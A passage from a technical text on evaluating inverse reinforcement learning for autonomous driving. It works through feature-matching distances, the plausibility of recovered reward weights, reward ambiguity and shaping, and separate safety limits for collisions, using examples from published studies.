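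| Middle lane | 6.00% | 5.42% | 0.006 | 0.006 (collision) | 0.716 (nasty) |

The closest match is the middle-lane driver, which is in collision 5.4 percent of the time, or more than three seconds in every minute. It scores so well because both drivers spend all their time in one lane, which leaves collisions as the only printed feature that can differ. The nice driver is more than eight times as far from its expert, almost entirely because of lane choice. (Its collision entry, 0.0001 against the expert's zero, contributes practically nothing to the distance.)

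In four of the five styles, the learned driver is at least six times as far from any other expert as from its own, which supports the authors' view that the algorithm reproduced the styles. The exception is the learned nasty driver, which is 0.187 from the nasty expert and 0.192 from the nice one, who never hit a car. Measured by the largest difference in any one feature, it is closer to the nice expert (0.133) than to the nasty one (0.147). Both measures weight differences in lane share and collision time equally, and the nasty expert happened to use the middle lane a lot.

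The learned nasty driver also spends more time in contact with other cars than the expert does, so the worst match in the table may well be the driver that is better than its expert at hitting cars. The distance between feature expectations doesn't distinguish a driver that falls short of the expert from one that goes further.

We can't tell which of these differences are real. The nice driver's left-lane share, for example, is 0.042 below the expert's. If the expert's 1,200 samples were independent, the standard error would be 0.010, and the difference would be more than four times as large. If they carry only as much information as about six independent samples, as in the earlier example, the standard error is 0.14, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

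The nine omitted features all record how far away the closest car in the lane is, so the printed distances exclude following distance entirely. Including these features could increase the distances but not reduce them. Because at most one of them is active at a time, the full distance for the middle-lane driver can be no more than about 1.33, but that limit is more than 200 times the printed distance.

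Two of the expert rows also contain the same numbers in a different order, which the paper doesn't explain. In the right-lane-nice demonstration, 847 samples are in the right lane, 349 on the right verge and 4 in the middle lane. In the right-lane-nasty demonstration, the first two numbers are swapped and the third is the same. Two separate drives by a person would hardly ever match this way to a tenth of a second. The swap may be an error, although the learned policies are close to both rows.

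The expert rows come from the same two-minute demonstration used to train each policy, so the comparison measures how closely each policy matches its training data. This is slightly more informative than the algorithm's stopping distance, because it measures the single policy that was selected rather than the mix of policies. It doesn't show how the policies would compare with a second demonstration.

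### A table with 208 features

In *Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks*, Sharifzadeh, Chiotellis and colleagues (2016) applied the projection algorithm to a more detailed highway simulator. They used a neural network for the reinforcement learning step to handle far more states. The car had 13 distance sensors, each with 16 distance bins, giving 208 binary features. It could steer left, steer right or go straight at constant speed, with at most two other cars ahead. They collected 90 demonstrations and stopped after six rounds.

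They had no true reward either, so instead they interpreted the weights, compared feature expectations and checked ordinary driving measures. On the driving measures, the learned driver avoided the walls and other cars in every scenario, and its jerk (how abruptly its acceleration changes) was close to the expert's.

The feature comparison lists absolute differences for 56 of the 208 features, covering seven sensors with eight distance bins each. The largest difference is 0.209, and 12 are above 0.1. Together, the differences give a Euclidean distance of 0.59, more than 11 times the nice driver's 0.051 in the 2004 table. Much of that gap arises because this comparison covers more features. The root-mean-square difference per feature is 0.078, less than four times the nice driver's 0.021.

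It's hard to say whether 0.59 is good, because the table has no random policy to compare it with. It also doesn't compare one part of the 90 demonstrations with another, although there were enough drives to do so. The differences are absolute, so a reader can't tell whether the learned driver stayed closer to obstacles than the expert or further away. The paper also doesn't say whether the test scenarios were new to the agent. The collision-free driving is easier to interpret than the feature differences, but the paper doesn't give the number of scenarios.

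### What recent driving papers report instead

Driving papers from 2025 and 2026 use several other substitutes for the true reward. One is how often the learned policy predicts the person's next action. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used recordings of 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Their baseline was adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward and a policy against a classifier trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's. The baseline policy's most probable action matched the person's 62.9 percent of the time. A version that varied how far ahead it planned raised this to 71.8 percent.

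Their test design is stricter than those of 2004 and 2016. Before any evaluation, they set aside four of the 22 traffic scenarios, chosen to balance success, crash and fuel-out rates. They used these four both to measure accuracy and to run roll-outs. All the participants drove the same 22 scenarios, so the evaluation tests whether the result generalizes to new traffic, but not whether it generalizes to new people.

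Roll-outs can help expose errors that action accuracy misses. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a 2026 survey, notes that small errors by a policy trained to copy actions can compound over a long drive. In the 2010 highway test, FIRL and MMPBoost (S) mispredicted almost the same share of the lawful expert's actions, 22.9 and 24.1 percent, but MMPBoost (S) was three and a half times as far from the expert in features as FIRL was.

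Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a model predicts rare manoeuvres. Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, used recordings of German highways to predict cut-ins, which are lane changes into a gap so small that the driver behind has to brake. The best models were right more than 75 percent of the time overall, but at most 51 percent of the cut-ins they predicted took place, and they predicted at most 49 percent of those that did. If one situation in five ended in a cut-in, a model that never predicted any would be 80 percent accurate. Song therefore reports the two cut-in figures separately. Only 4.4 percent of the cut-ins predicted by an older physics-based model took place.

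*Driving Like Yourself* (2026) introduces a driving-style benchmark that scores how closely a policy's driving in simulation resembles a particular person's. Inverse reinforcement learning scored 0.659, below plain copying of actions at 0.681 and the benchmark's own method at 0.706. Models of different drivers, compared with each other in identical scenes, scored 0.638 on one route and 0.672 on another. If the scores are comparable across these tests, the policy from inverse reinforcement learning resembled its target about as much as one driver's model resembles another's. The 50 people surveyed consistently preferred the benchmark's own method to an unpersonalized baseline.

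The remaining approach is to write a score by hand. *IRL-VLA* (2025) starts from nine human-designed measures, including at-fault collisions, staying within the drivable area and obeying traffic lights. A model learns to predict them, and their weighted sum becomes the reward for training a driving policy. Such a score can penalize collisions even if the expert never had one, while comparing averages penalizes them only weakly. But the weights again need the kind of justification that Knox and colleagues looked for in hand-written rewards. And once a policy has trained on the score, a high result is also partly a check that training converged.

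## Checking whether the recovered reward weights are plausible

Two drivers can have the same feature averages for different reasons. One may keep clear of other cars out of caution, while the other happened to be on an empty road. Evaluators therefore also ask whether a sensible driver could have the recovered reward weights. They can check the signs of the weights, the trade-offs between them, whether repeated fits give the same weights, and how a policy optimised for the recovered reward drives in new traffic.

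Abbeel and Ng published these weights for the five learned drivers in their highway table:

| Style | Collision | Left verge | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Right verge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | −0.0767 | −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
| Nasty | 0.2340 | −0.1098 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 | −0.0056 |
| Right lane nice | −0.1056 | −0.0051 | −0.0573 | −0.0386 | 0.0929 | 0.0081 |
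| Right lane nasty | 0.1079 | −0.0001 | −0.0487 | −0.0666 | 0.0590 | 0.0564 |
| Middle lane | 0.0094 | −0.0108 | −0.2765 | 0.8126 | −0.5099 | −0.0154 |

### Signs

The nice driver's weights look right. Collisions and both verges have negative weights, and the three lanes have positive ones. The right lane has the highest weight, followed by the middle lane, the left lane and the verges, as that style's description requires. The nasty driver's largest weight is a positive one on collisions. Only the middle-lane driver's weights look odd, because collisions have a small positive weight even though the style was to ignore other cars.

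Most of these signs follow from the arithmetic of the algorithm. The projection method sets the weights to the expert's feature expectations minus those of a mix of earlier policies, so a feature gets a positive weight whenever the expert shows more of it than the mix does. The nice expert never collided, so its collision weight is zero minus the mix's time in collision, which can't be positive. A driver who looked at a phone for the whole two minutes and happened not to hit anything would have received the same sign. The middle-lane expert's collision weight was positive because that driver ignored other cars and hit them slightly more often than the mix did.

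We can see the subtraction in the table. The car is always in exactly one of the five positions, so the shares of time sum to 1 for both the expert and the mix, and the differences must sum to 0. In every row, the five position weights do sum to 0, to within 0.0001. (The max-margin version also produces weights that point from a mix towards the expert, so the sums don't reveal which version Abbeel and Ng used for driving.)

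The sign of a lane weight therefore means nothing by itself, because only the differences between position weights affect the driving. If we subtract 0.02 from all five of the nice driver's position weights, the weights for the left and middle lanes fall to about −0.012. But every policy then loses exactly 0.02 of reward at every step, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

Maximum-entropy methods have a similar problem with events that never happen. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) fitted weights to individual drivers on a Californian highway, with a penalty of λ times the squared weights. This penalty leaves a difference between the expert's total for each feature and the model's, equal to 2λ times the feature's weight. If the expert's total for collisions is 0, the weight must be −(model's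 total)/(2λ). With their λ of 0.01, a weight of −10 would correspond to a predicted collision total of 0.2 over all the training scenes. A different λ would give a different weight for the same driver, and with no penalty the weight would fall without limit. The researchers avoided this by fixing the collision weight at −10, which gave a more accurate model than learning it, but this means the weight, though sensible, is not a finding about the drivers.

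### Trade-off ratios

The ratios of the weights are more informative than their signs because they show how much the car would give up to avoid a collision. The nice driver's reward is 0.0318 − 0.0078 = 0.0240 higher per step in the right lane than in the middle one. A step in collision lowers the reward by 0.0767, about 3.2 times as much. So about a third of a second in the right lane instead of the middle offsets a tenth of a second in contact with another car.

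This doesn't fit the description of the style, which puts avoiding collisions above everything else. We can compare two drives of 1,200 steps:

- in the middle lane throughout, with no contact: 1,200 × 0.0078 = 9.4
- in the right lane throughout, with 37 seconds of contact: 1,200 × 0.0318 − 370 × 0.0767 = 9.8

The second drive gets the higher score. The learned nice driver was still in contact with another car only 0.01 percent of the time, probably because it rarely faced such a choice. In the simulated traffic, it could spend most of its time in the right lane and leave it briefly to pass.

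The ratio also shows that the odd sign on the middle-lane driver's collision weight is harmless. A step in the middle lane is worth 1.0891 more than one in the left lane, about 116 times the collision weight. With the printed weights, changing +0.0094 to −0.0094 would not make it worth leaving the lane to avoid a collision. An evaluator who checked only signs would flag this weight and pass the nice driver's, although the nice driver's weight is the one that doesn't match the driver's description.

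Both calculations leave out nine of the 15 weights, those on distances to other cars, which Abbeel and Ng don't print. The missing weights affect how to interpret the collision weight, because a car that hits the one ahead no longer receives any penalty for being close behind it. If the weight for being one car length behind another car were −0.2, hitting that car would raise the reward.

The right-lane-nasty driver's behavior suggests that the missing weights affect the driving. Its printed weight for the right lane (0.0590) is slightly higher than its weight for the right verge (0.0564), and it gets a further 0.1079 per step for hitting cars, which are on the road. On these six weights alone, it should never leave the right lane, but it spends 73 percent of its time on the verge.

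If the weights came from the max-margin version, which always produces a vector of length 1, we can also estimate how much of that length comes from the unprinted weights. The squares of the nice driver's six printed weights sum to 0.009, so the other nine would account for more than 99 percent of the squared length. For the middle-lane driver, the squares of the six printed weights sum to 0.997, so the other nine would account for about 0.3 percent. We can't do this calculation if the weights came from the projection version, because their length isn't fixed.

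### What collision rate would the reward accept?

Knox and colleagues turned the trade-off between progress and collisions into a test for hand-written driving rewards, and an evaluator can apply it to learned ones too. They compare three drives: a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. People would rank them in the order success, parked, crash. There is then some probability p of success at which a gamble between the successful trip and the crash is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

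G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

where G is the total reward of a drive. A driver who succeeds less often than p would do better, by this reward, to stay at home.

Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and −100 for a crash, and the trip is 10 km long. A successful trip scores 10, a trip that ends in a crash halfway scores 5 − 100 = −95, and a parked car scores 0. Driving and parking have the same expected score when the probability of a successful trip is 95/105, or about 0.905, which is 9.5 successful trips for every crash. The successful trips cover 95 km and the crashed trip adds 5, so the break-even rate is one crash every 100 km. In general, the break-even distance between crashes is the crash penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. If an evaluator wants a car that goes at least 500,000 km between crashes, the penalty has to be at least 500,000 times the reward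 per kilometre.

Knox and colleagues could apply this to nine published reward functions. Seven scored the crash above the parked car, so they failed before risk was considered. The other two ranked the drives correctly but allowed far too many crashes. Even the stricter of the two would rate a driver as acceptable who crashes 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

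They consider a possible defence of such low penalties. Under a heavy penalty, a learning car that still crashes often may correctly learn not to move, and then never improve. They propose keeping the true penalty fixed as part of the task, but starting training with a smaller one and raising it to the true value as the car improves. An evaluator who finds a weak collision weight should therefore check whether it is the final weight or one used earlier in training.

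### Why the same driving fits many rewards

Even weights that pass these tests may not be the expert's. Ng and Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does adding a constant to the reward at every step, as with the lane weights above.

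A less obvious change is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. We choose any number Φ(s) for each state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Over a whole drive, the additions cancel in pairs:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every policy that starts in s₀ therefore gains or loses the same amount. For example, take a road with two lanes, γ = 0.9, and a reward of 1 for each step that starts in the right lane. Let Φ be 0 in the right lane and 5 in the middle lane.

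| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the right lane | 1 | 1 |
| Right lane to middle lane | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 |
| Stay in the middle lane | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |
| Middle lane to right lane | 0 | −5 |

The best policy under both rewards is to keep right, although the last column alone might suggest that this driver likes leaving the right lane and dislikes returning to it. A car that starts in the right lane and stays there earns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 under both rewards. If it moves to the middle lane and stays there, it earns 1 under both, because the shaped total is 5.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 1.

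The 2004 rewards depend only on the current state, so they generally can't include shaping like this. A reward with a feature for changing lanes or a neural network that scores moves can include it.

Shaping is harmless if the reward depends on where the car ends up, but it can cause problems if the reward depends on the action and the road changes. Suppose steering out of the right lane earns 5.5 whether or not the car changes lanes. On an icy road where this steering fails half the time but steering back always works, the best policy under this reward is to keep steering out of the right lane and back. That policy earns 22.4, compared with 10 for staying put.

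*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that a guarantee for new dynamics requires knowing the true reward up to a constant, which is much more than we can usually learn from one expert's behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what different kinds of data leave undetermined. Maximum-entropy methods assume that the expert usually, but not always, chooses well. This rules out the zero reward, and it fixes the scale because smaller weights produce more random driving. Even if the assumption is correct and we know the exact probability of every action, we still can't distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping.

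Features that always occur together cause another ambiguity. If hard braking and near misses coincide in every recording, a reward with a weight of −1 on braking, one with −1 on near misses and one with −0.5 on each all give every recorded drive the same score. The three rewards give different scores when a car brakes hard for a red light with nobody near it.

### Stability across restarts and data splits

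An evaluator can look for some of these ambiguities by fitting the weights several times and comparing the results. Before comparing two sets of weights, the evaluator should take the weights on features that always sum to 1, such as the lane shares, and subtract their average from each, and should rescale both sets to the same length. Otherwise two sets that produce identical driving may look different.

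Restarting the algorithm from different initial weights is the easier test, but for some methods it shows very little. The maximum-entropy objective is concave when the reward is a weighted sum of features and the list of candidate drives is fixed, so it has no separate peaks to get stuck on. With a penalty on large weights, there is exactly one best set of weights, and every restart should find it whether or not it resembles what the driver wanted.

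Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving with Style*, started from both random weights and weights that a motion-planning expert had tuned by hand. They recorded human driving in a Volkswagen prototype and fitted 12 weights separately for straight and curvy roads, which gave four learned rewards. They read the weights as preferences that depend on the type of road. (In their convention the reward is minus the weighted sum, so a larger weight means that the driver avoids the feature more.)

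Learning that started from random weights reduced the average distance between the car's planned path and the human's by 73 percent on straight test roads and 43 percent on curvy ones, while learning that started from the hand-tuned weights reduced it by 22 and 4 percent. These percentages mostly reflect how bad each starting point was. The two runs also differed in more than their initial weights, because those weights affected which of the planner's own paths served as the human demonstration.

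Refitting the weights on different drives is a better test. In the projection method, any error in the expert's averages passes into the weights. The nice driver's weights for the left and middle lanes differ by 0.0001, one unit in the last printed digit, and they come from a single two-minute recording, so another recording could easily reverse their order. With more drives, the evaluator can resample whole drives, refit the weights each time and report an interval for every trade-off ratio.

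A wide interval may reflect a driver's priorities varying from one drive to the next rather than a poor fit. Ozkan, Rocque and Ma (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning*, fitted a distribution of cost functions to each driver instead of a single one. On data from a driving simulator, the distribution reproduced each person's driving better than a single-cost baseline.

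The evaluator should also vary the assumptions about other drivers. Some methods assume from the start which of two interacting drivers leads and which follows. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, warn that this can produce incorrect rewards when the recordings don't fit those roles. If a driver slows down because the other car is clearly not going to yield, a method that treats the first driver as the leader may infer that they like driving slowly. Tian and colleagues instead estimate how many steps ahead each driver reasons about the other, and found that this explained real driving better. Refitting on more data wouldn't reveal the error, because every fit would use the same mistaken assumption.

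### Measuring the distance between two rewards

With many features, comparing weights one at a time becomes impractical. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a single number called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison). It takes three steps:

1. Convert each reward to a standard form that is the same for all its shaped versions.
2. Score a large set of moves with both standardised rewards and calculate the correlation ρ between the scores.
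3. Take √((1 − ρ)/2) as the distance.

The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only by shaping, a constant or a positive scale, and 1 if they are exact opposites. Two rewards with a correlation of 0.98 are 0.1 apart.

Judging whether a learned reward is correct would require measuring its distance from the true reward, which nobody has in driving. A hand-tuned reward is a poor substitute. Rosbach and colleagues had one, but their learned rewards produced driving closer to the human's than it did, so a large distance from the hand-tuned weights might have been a good sign. EPIC is still useful for comparing learned rewards with each other, for example those learned from two halves of the data.

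The set of moves in step 2 has to include crashes and near misses, which usually means generating them in a simulator. If the evaluator takes all the moves from the nice expert's recording, which contains no collisions, changing the nice driver's collision weight from −0.0767 to +0.0767 leaves the distance at exactly 0.

### Optimising the reward in new traffic

The last check is to optimise a new policy for the learned reward, on roads and in traffic that weren't part of the training, and watch how it drives. This shows which behaviour the reward favours, whereas running the original policy there may show behaviour that suits the old traffic.

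The nice driver's weights illustrate what this check could find. If there is a slow car in the right lane, driving through it would mean one second of contact, while going round it in light traffic would take two seconds in the middle lane. Over those two seconds, the detour earns 20 × 0.0078 = 0.16 and staying in the right lane earns 20 × 0.0318 − 10 × 0.0767 = −0.13, so the car goes round. In denser traffic, the detour might take four seconds. It then earns 40 × 0.0078 = 0.31, while driving through the other car earns 40 × 0.0318 − 10 × 0.0767 = 0.51, so the car should hit it according to the printed weights. The missing distance weights could change this result, but testing only in light traffic would not reveal the potential problem.

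Knox and colleagues recommend the same comparison for finding loopholes. The evaluator takes a drive with undesirable behaviour, changes it just enough to remove that behaviour, and calculates the reward for both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. In a common example, a car circles forever to collect points for progress and never arrives.

Researchers who learn rewards from real driving rarely go this far. In *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration*, Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015) fitted separate weights to individual highway drivers and used them to reproduce distinct styles. In *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) object that this study and one by Rosbach and colleagues either ignored other road users or predicted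 their motion with very simple models, such as constant speed.

Huang, Wu and Lv interpret the weights separately for each driver. For most drivers, keeping a distance from the cars in front and behind mattered a great deal, while the importance of speed, comfort and consideration for others varied. One driver's weights favoured speed over comfort and penalised making others brake. The model gave a probability of nearly 75 percent to overtaking on the right, which the driver did. Another driver's weights favoured comfort, and the model gave a probability of 88 percent to staying in the lane.

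To test the weights, the researchers took 50 five-second scenes from each vehicle's recording, trained on 35 and tested on the other 15. They measured the distance from the human's final position to the nearest of the model's three most likely final positions. The average error was 1.57 metres in training and 2.07 metres in testing, which they describe as a slight deterioration. But each recording lasted only 50 to 70 seconds, so the scenes must overlap heavily, and most test scenes probably shared several seconds with a training scene.

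In a later, more revealing test in the same study, the simulator used forecasts of the surrounding cars' movements instead of replaying their real ones. The error of the personal weights rose from 2.07 to 2.32 metres. A single set of weights for all drivers had a larger error, but it rose only from 2.68 to 2.72 metres. The personal weights were more sensitive to errors in predicting other cars, which the researchers attribute mainly to the large weights that most drivers had on the risk features.

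They also warn that their reward scores only about 30 candidate paths per scene, and that it is an open question whether it would work for ordinary reinforcement learning. An optimiser with more freedom could find paths unlike any of the candidates.

The 2022 study by Huang and colleagues has the same limitation. They kept the reward as a weighted sum of seven features so that people could interpret it, and tested it on 2,246 urban scenes by comparing the chosen path with the human's. Two learning methods, maximum entropy and maximum margin, performed about equally well, and both did much better than hand-tuned weights. So a good score supports learning the weights from data, but it doesn't identify the drivers' own weights. The tests were also open-loop, meaning that the path the car chose didn't affect the situations it faced next.

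### What inspection catches

Reading the weights is still worth the small effort. Anybody who saw the nasty driver's weight of +0.2340 on collisions would know, without running a simulation, that the reward encourages crashes. Inspection also catches a reversed sign in the code, or a speed in kilometres per hour where the weight assumes metres per second.

This check can also reveal missing features. Knox and colleagues note that leaving an attribute out of a reward amounts to being indifferent to it. Abbeel and Ng's features leave out pedestrians, speed and lane changes, so every recovered reward gives these a weight of zero, however the expert drove. The opposite mistake is to count one outcome twice. If a reward has separate penalties for collisions and repair costs, the same damage counts towards both, so neither weight alone shows the full penalty for a crash.

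The evaluator should also ask whether something other than the reward keeps the car safe. Rosbach and colleagues' planner selects only paths that satisfy separate constraints, and good driving by such a planner is weak evidence that its reward penalises collisions enough. They also switched off object recognition and recorded only static scenes, so their weights reflect the driver's preferences about comfort and lane position but not how the driver treats other cars.

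Plausible weights are weakest as evidence when somebody has already selected them for their plausibility. The researchers behind eight of the hand-written rewards told Knox and colleagues that they had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. A team can do the same with learned weights by changing the features or the penalty until the signs look right. An evaluator should ask how many fits the team discarded and what weights those fits produced.

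These checks also take a lot of manual work. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from a manual list of eight sanity checks. It describes checking by hand whether a reward encourages undesired behaviour as impractical in a domain as complex as driving, and suggests starting with software that generates critical traffic scenarios.

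## How an unsafe driver can match the expert's averages

A learned driver can have plausible weights and a small feature distance and still be dangerous. Many ways of driving produce the same averages, which is why Osa and colleagues call feature matching ambiguous. In other cases the averages differ, but the difference that matters is too small to affect the distance.

### Rare events

The learned nice driver in the 2004 highway test spends 0.0001 of the time in collision, compared with 0.0000 for the expert. The simulator runs at ten samples a second, or 36,000 an hour, so even this small difference amounts to 3.6 samples of contact an hour. If a typical collision lasts half a second, or five samples, the driver hits another car about every 83 minutes.

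Almost all of the squared feature distance comes from the choice of lane:

| Feature | Learned minus expert | Share of squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Left lane | −0.0421 | 69% |
| Middle lane | +0.0254 | 25% |
| Right verge | +0.0106 | 4.4% |
| Right lane | +0.0058 | 1.3% |
| Left verge | +0.0004 | 0.006% |
| Collision | +0.0001 | 0.0004% |

Squaring shrinks small differences, but adding up the absolute differences instead would raise collisions' share of the total only to 0.12 percent. Even if the driver spent 84 seconds of every hour in contact with other cars, the distance would grow by only a tenth, from 0.051 to 0.056.

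An evaluator could multiply the collision feature by 421 so that its difference counted as much as the left-lane difference, but this would also magnify the sampling error. A single sample of contact in the expert's two minutes would then shift the distance between the driver and the expert by up to 0.35, about seven times what that distance was before the multiplication.

The table also doesn't show that the expert is safer, because at the learned driver's rate, two minutes of driving would contain only 0.12 samples of contact on average. It is more useful to convert the learned driver's share into collisions per hour and ask whether that rate is acceptable.

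### When lane choice decides the ranking

In Brown and Niekum's driving test, as we saw earlier, lane choice outweighed collisions. Their demonstration was a single run of 100 steps in which the car changed lanes at random but never hit anything or left the road. They compared it with three policies on six features, one for each lane and verge and one for collisions. With their discount factor of 0.9, no feature's total can exceed 10. The results are averages over 20 repetitions:

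| Policy | Collisions | Largest feature difference |
|---|---|---|
| Right-safe: avoids other cars and the verges, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 |
| On-road: avoids the verges, changes lanes at random, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 |
| Nasty: avoids the verges, tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 |

The only policy without collisions matches the demonstration's feature expectations least closely. The on-road policy matches them most closely because it changes lanes at random, as the demonstration does, so its lane totals are similar. The lane totals of a car that always kept to the right lane would differ by about 6.7 from those of a car that spent a third of its time in each lane.

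If the collision figures are counts per 100 steps, the nasty policy is in contact with other cars 43 percent of the time. That would make a difference of about 4.3 in the collision feature, close to the policy's score of 4.11. These collisions would then count for less than preferring one lane. Chance also affects the scores. The first 22 steps carry 90 percent of the weight at this discount, so a long stay in one lane at the start of the demonstration can change the scores considerably.

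The numbers are still useful as bounds. If the true reward depended only on staying out of the right lane, the right-safe policy could do 5.51 worse than the demonstrator. But each policy's worst case comes from a different reward, so the bounds don't rank the policies by safety. Brown and Niekum's Bayesian method, which gives more weight to rewards that explain the demonstration, ranked all three policies correctly.

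An evaluator can spot the problem by ranking the policies once by feature difference and once by collisions. If the two rankings disagree, the evaluator can then check which feature produces the largest difference for each policy.

### Separate limits for critical events

Giving each critical event its own limit, such as a maximum number of collisions per thousand hours, addresses both problems directly. A driver that exceeds a limit then fails, however well it matches the expert's lane choice.

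Traffic simulation researchers already separate such events to some extent. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) reports the rates of abnormal events alongside its comparisons of speed, turning and distance to the nearest road user. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a realism score that counts collisions separately from distances and gives them extra weight because they are critical to safety. Extra weight is weaker than a limit, though, because good scores on everything else can still offset a bad collision score.

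A limit on collisions isn't enough by itself either. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that a policy can bring the collision rate to zero by never moving, so the evaluator must also require some progress.

Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, measured how much a safety limit reduces performance. They began with an agent crossing an 8 by 8 grid in which some cells are unsafe and a fifth of the moves are random. The expert's policy has a 24.6 percent chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps, but all 10,000 demonstrations avoid those cells. This practically can't happen by chance, so the demonstrations are like driving recordings with the crashes removed.

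From these demonstrations, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm learned a policy with an 82.6 percent chance of entering an unsafe cell. The four features measured closeness to four cells, and the learned reward barely distinguished the unsafe cells from their neighbours. Imprecise matching may also explain part of the increase, because the algorithm could stop at a feature distance of 10 even though no single feature's total could exceed 100.

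Zhou and Li then added a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state from the transition probabilities. Their method works as follows:

1. Learn a policy and calculate its probability of reaching an unsafe state.
2. If the probability is within the limit, add the policy to the safe candidates.
3. If not, generate a counterexample, which is a set of unsafe paths whose combined probability exceeds the limit.
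4. Choose new weights that separate the expert from the safe candidates, and the safe candidates from the counterexamples.
5. Find the best policy for those weights and repeat, giving more emphasis to the counterexamples when policies keep failing.

If the method finds no safe policy within the feature tolerance, it returns the safe candidate closest to the expert. It needs a safe policy to start from, but that policy can be otherwise useless, such as one that keeps the agent in its first cell. With a limit of 20 percent, the grid policy's risk fell to 19.0 percent, below the expert's.

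The second test used a cart that has to balance a pole for up to 200 steps. A run is unsafe if the pole leans more than 20 degrees while the cart is too far out on the same side. All 2,000 demonstrations were safe and lasted the full 200 steps.

| Policy | Chance of an unsafe state | Average steps balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship learning alone | 49.1% | 165 |
| With a limit of 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
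| With a limit of 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| With a limit of 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest possible policy | 0.0% | 8 |

The 10 percent limit removed most of the risk and reduced performance by 29 steps, while the 5 percent limit halved performance. The safest policy lets the pole fall. The model checker used a model built from sampled data, so its guarantee holds for the simulated cart only if that model is accurate. Similarly, a limit checked in a driving simulator holds on a real road only if the simulator is accurate.

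In a third test, with a car on a hill, the policy from apprenticeship learning had a 69.2 percent chance of breaking the speed limits. It never came within the tolerance for matching the expert, so it isn't an example of an unsafe driver matching the expert's averages.

### Combinations that separate averages lose

Suppose an expert spends half the time on a motorway, driving at 30 metres per second and 40 metres behind the car ahead, and the other half in town, driving at 15 metres per second and 20 metres behind. The learned driver goes at the same speeds but swaps the gaps, keeping 20 metres on the motorway and 40 metres in town.

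| | Expert | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at 30 m/s | 40 m | 20 m |
| Gap at 15 m/s | 20 m | 40 m |
| Average speed | 22.5 m/s | 22.5 m/s |
| Average gap | 30 m | 30 m |
| Headway at 30 m/s | 1.33 s | 0.67 s |
| Average headway | 1.33 s | 1.67 s |
| Average of speed × gap | 750 | 600 |
| Time with a headway below 1 s | 0% | 50% |

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard on the motorway and the driver behind brakes equally hard one second later. The second car travels 30 metres during that second, so it needs a gap of at least 30 metres, or a headway (gap divided by speed) of one second. The expert leaves 40 metres, but the learned driver leaves 20 and would hit the car ahead. The feature distance between them is still zero because their average speed and average gap are the same.

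Adding the average headway makes things worse, because the learned driver's unnecessarily long headway in town more than makes up for the short one on the motorway. The product of speed and gap does reveal the swap. Baimukashev and colleagues add features of this kind, and their experiments suggest that plain averages can miss most of what matters. On CartPole, learning from the four state variables alone scored 8.4, compared with 455 for their selected features. This is probably because a pole that falls left as often as right has an average angle of zero, just like a pole that stays upright.

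Even drivers who match on the averages of squares and products can differ in safety. Take two drivers who both travel at a constant 25 metres per second. The first has a gap of 20 metres half the time and 40 metres the other half. The second has a gap of about 33.6 metres most of the time, but spends 11.3 percent of the time just 2 metres behind the car ahead. Both have an average gap of 30 metres and a variance of 100, so they match on the averages of speed, gap, their squares and their product. The share of time with a headway below one second differs, but it is 50 percent for the first driver and 11.3 percent for the second, which wrongly makes the second look safer.

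Under that threshold, 0.8 seconds and 0.08 seconds count the same. A threshold of half a second gives 0 and 11.3 percent, so the evaluator should use several thresholds.

Another reply is to compare the drivers within each situation. In the motorway half of the first example, the average gap is 40 metres for the expert and 20 for the learned driver, so the swap is obvious. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* includes a version of this in its goal, which requires the feature distance to be at most ε from every starting state. Montali and colleagues also compare behaviour scenario by scenario. They found that comparing speed and jerk over a whole dataset had limited sensitivity.

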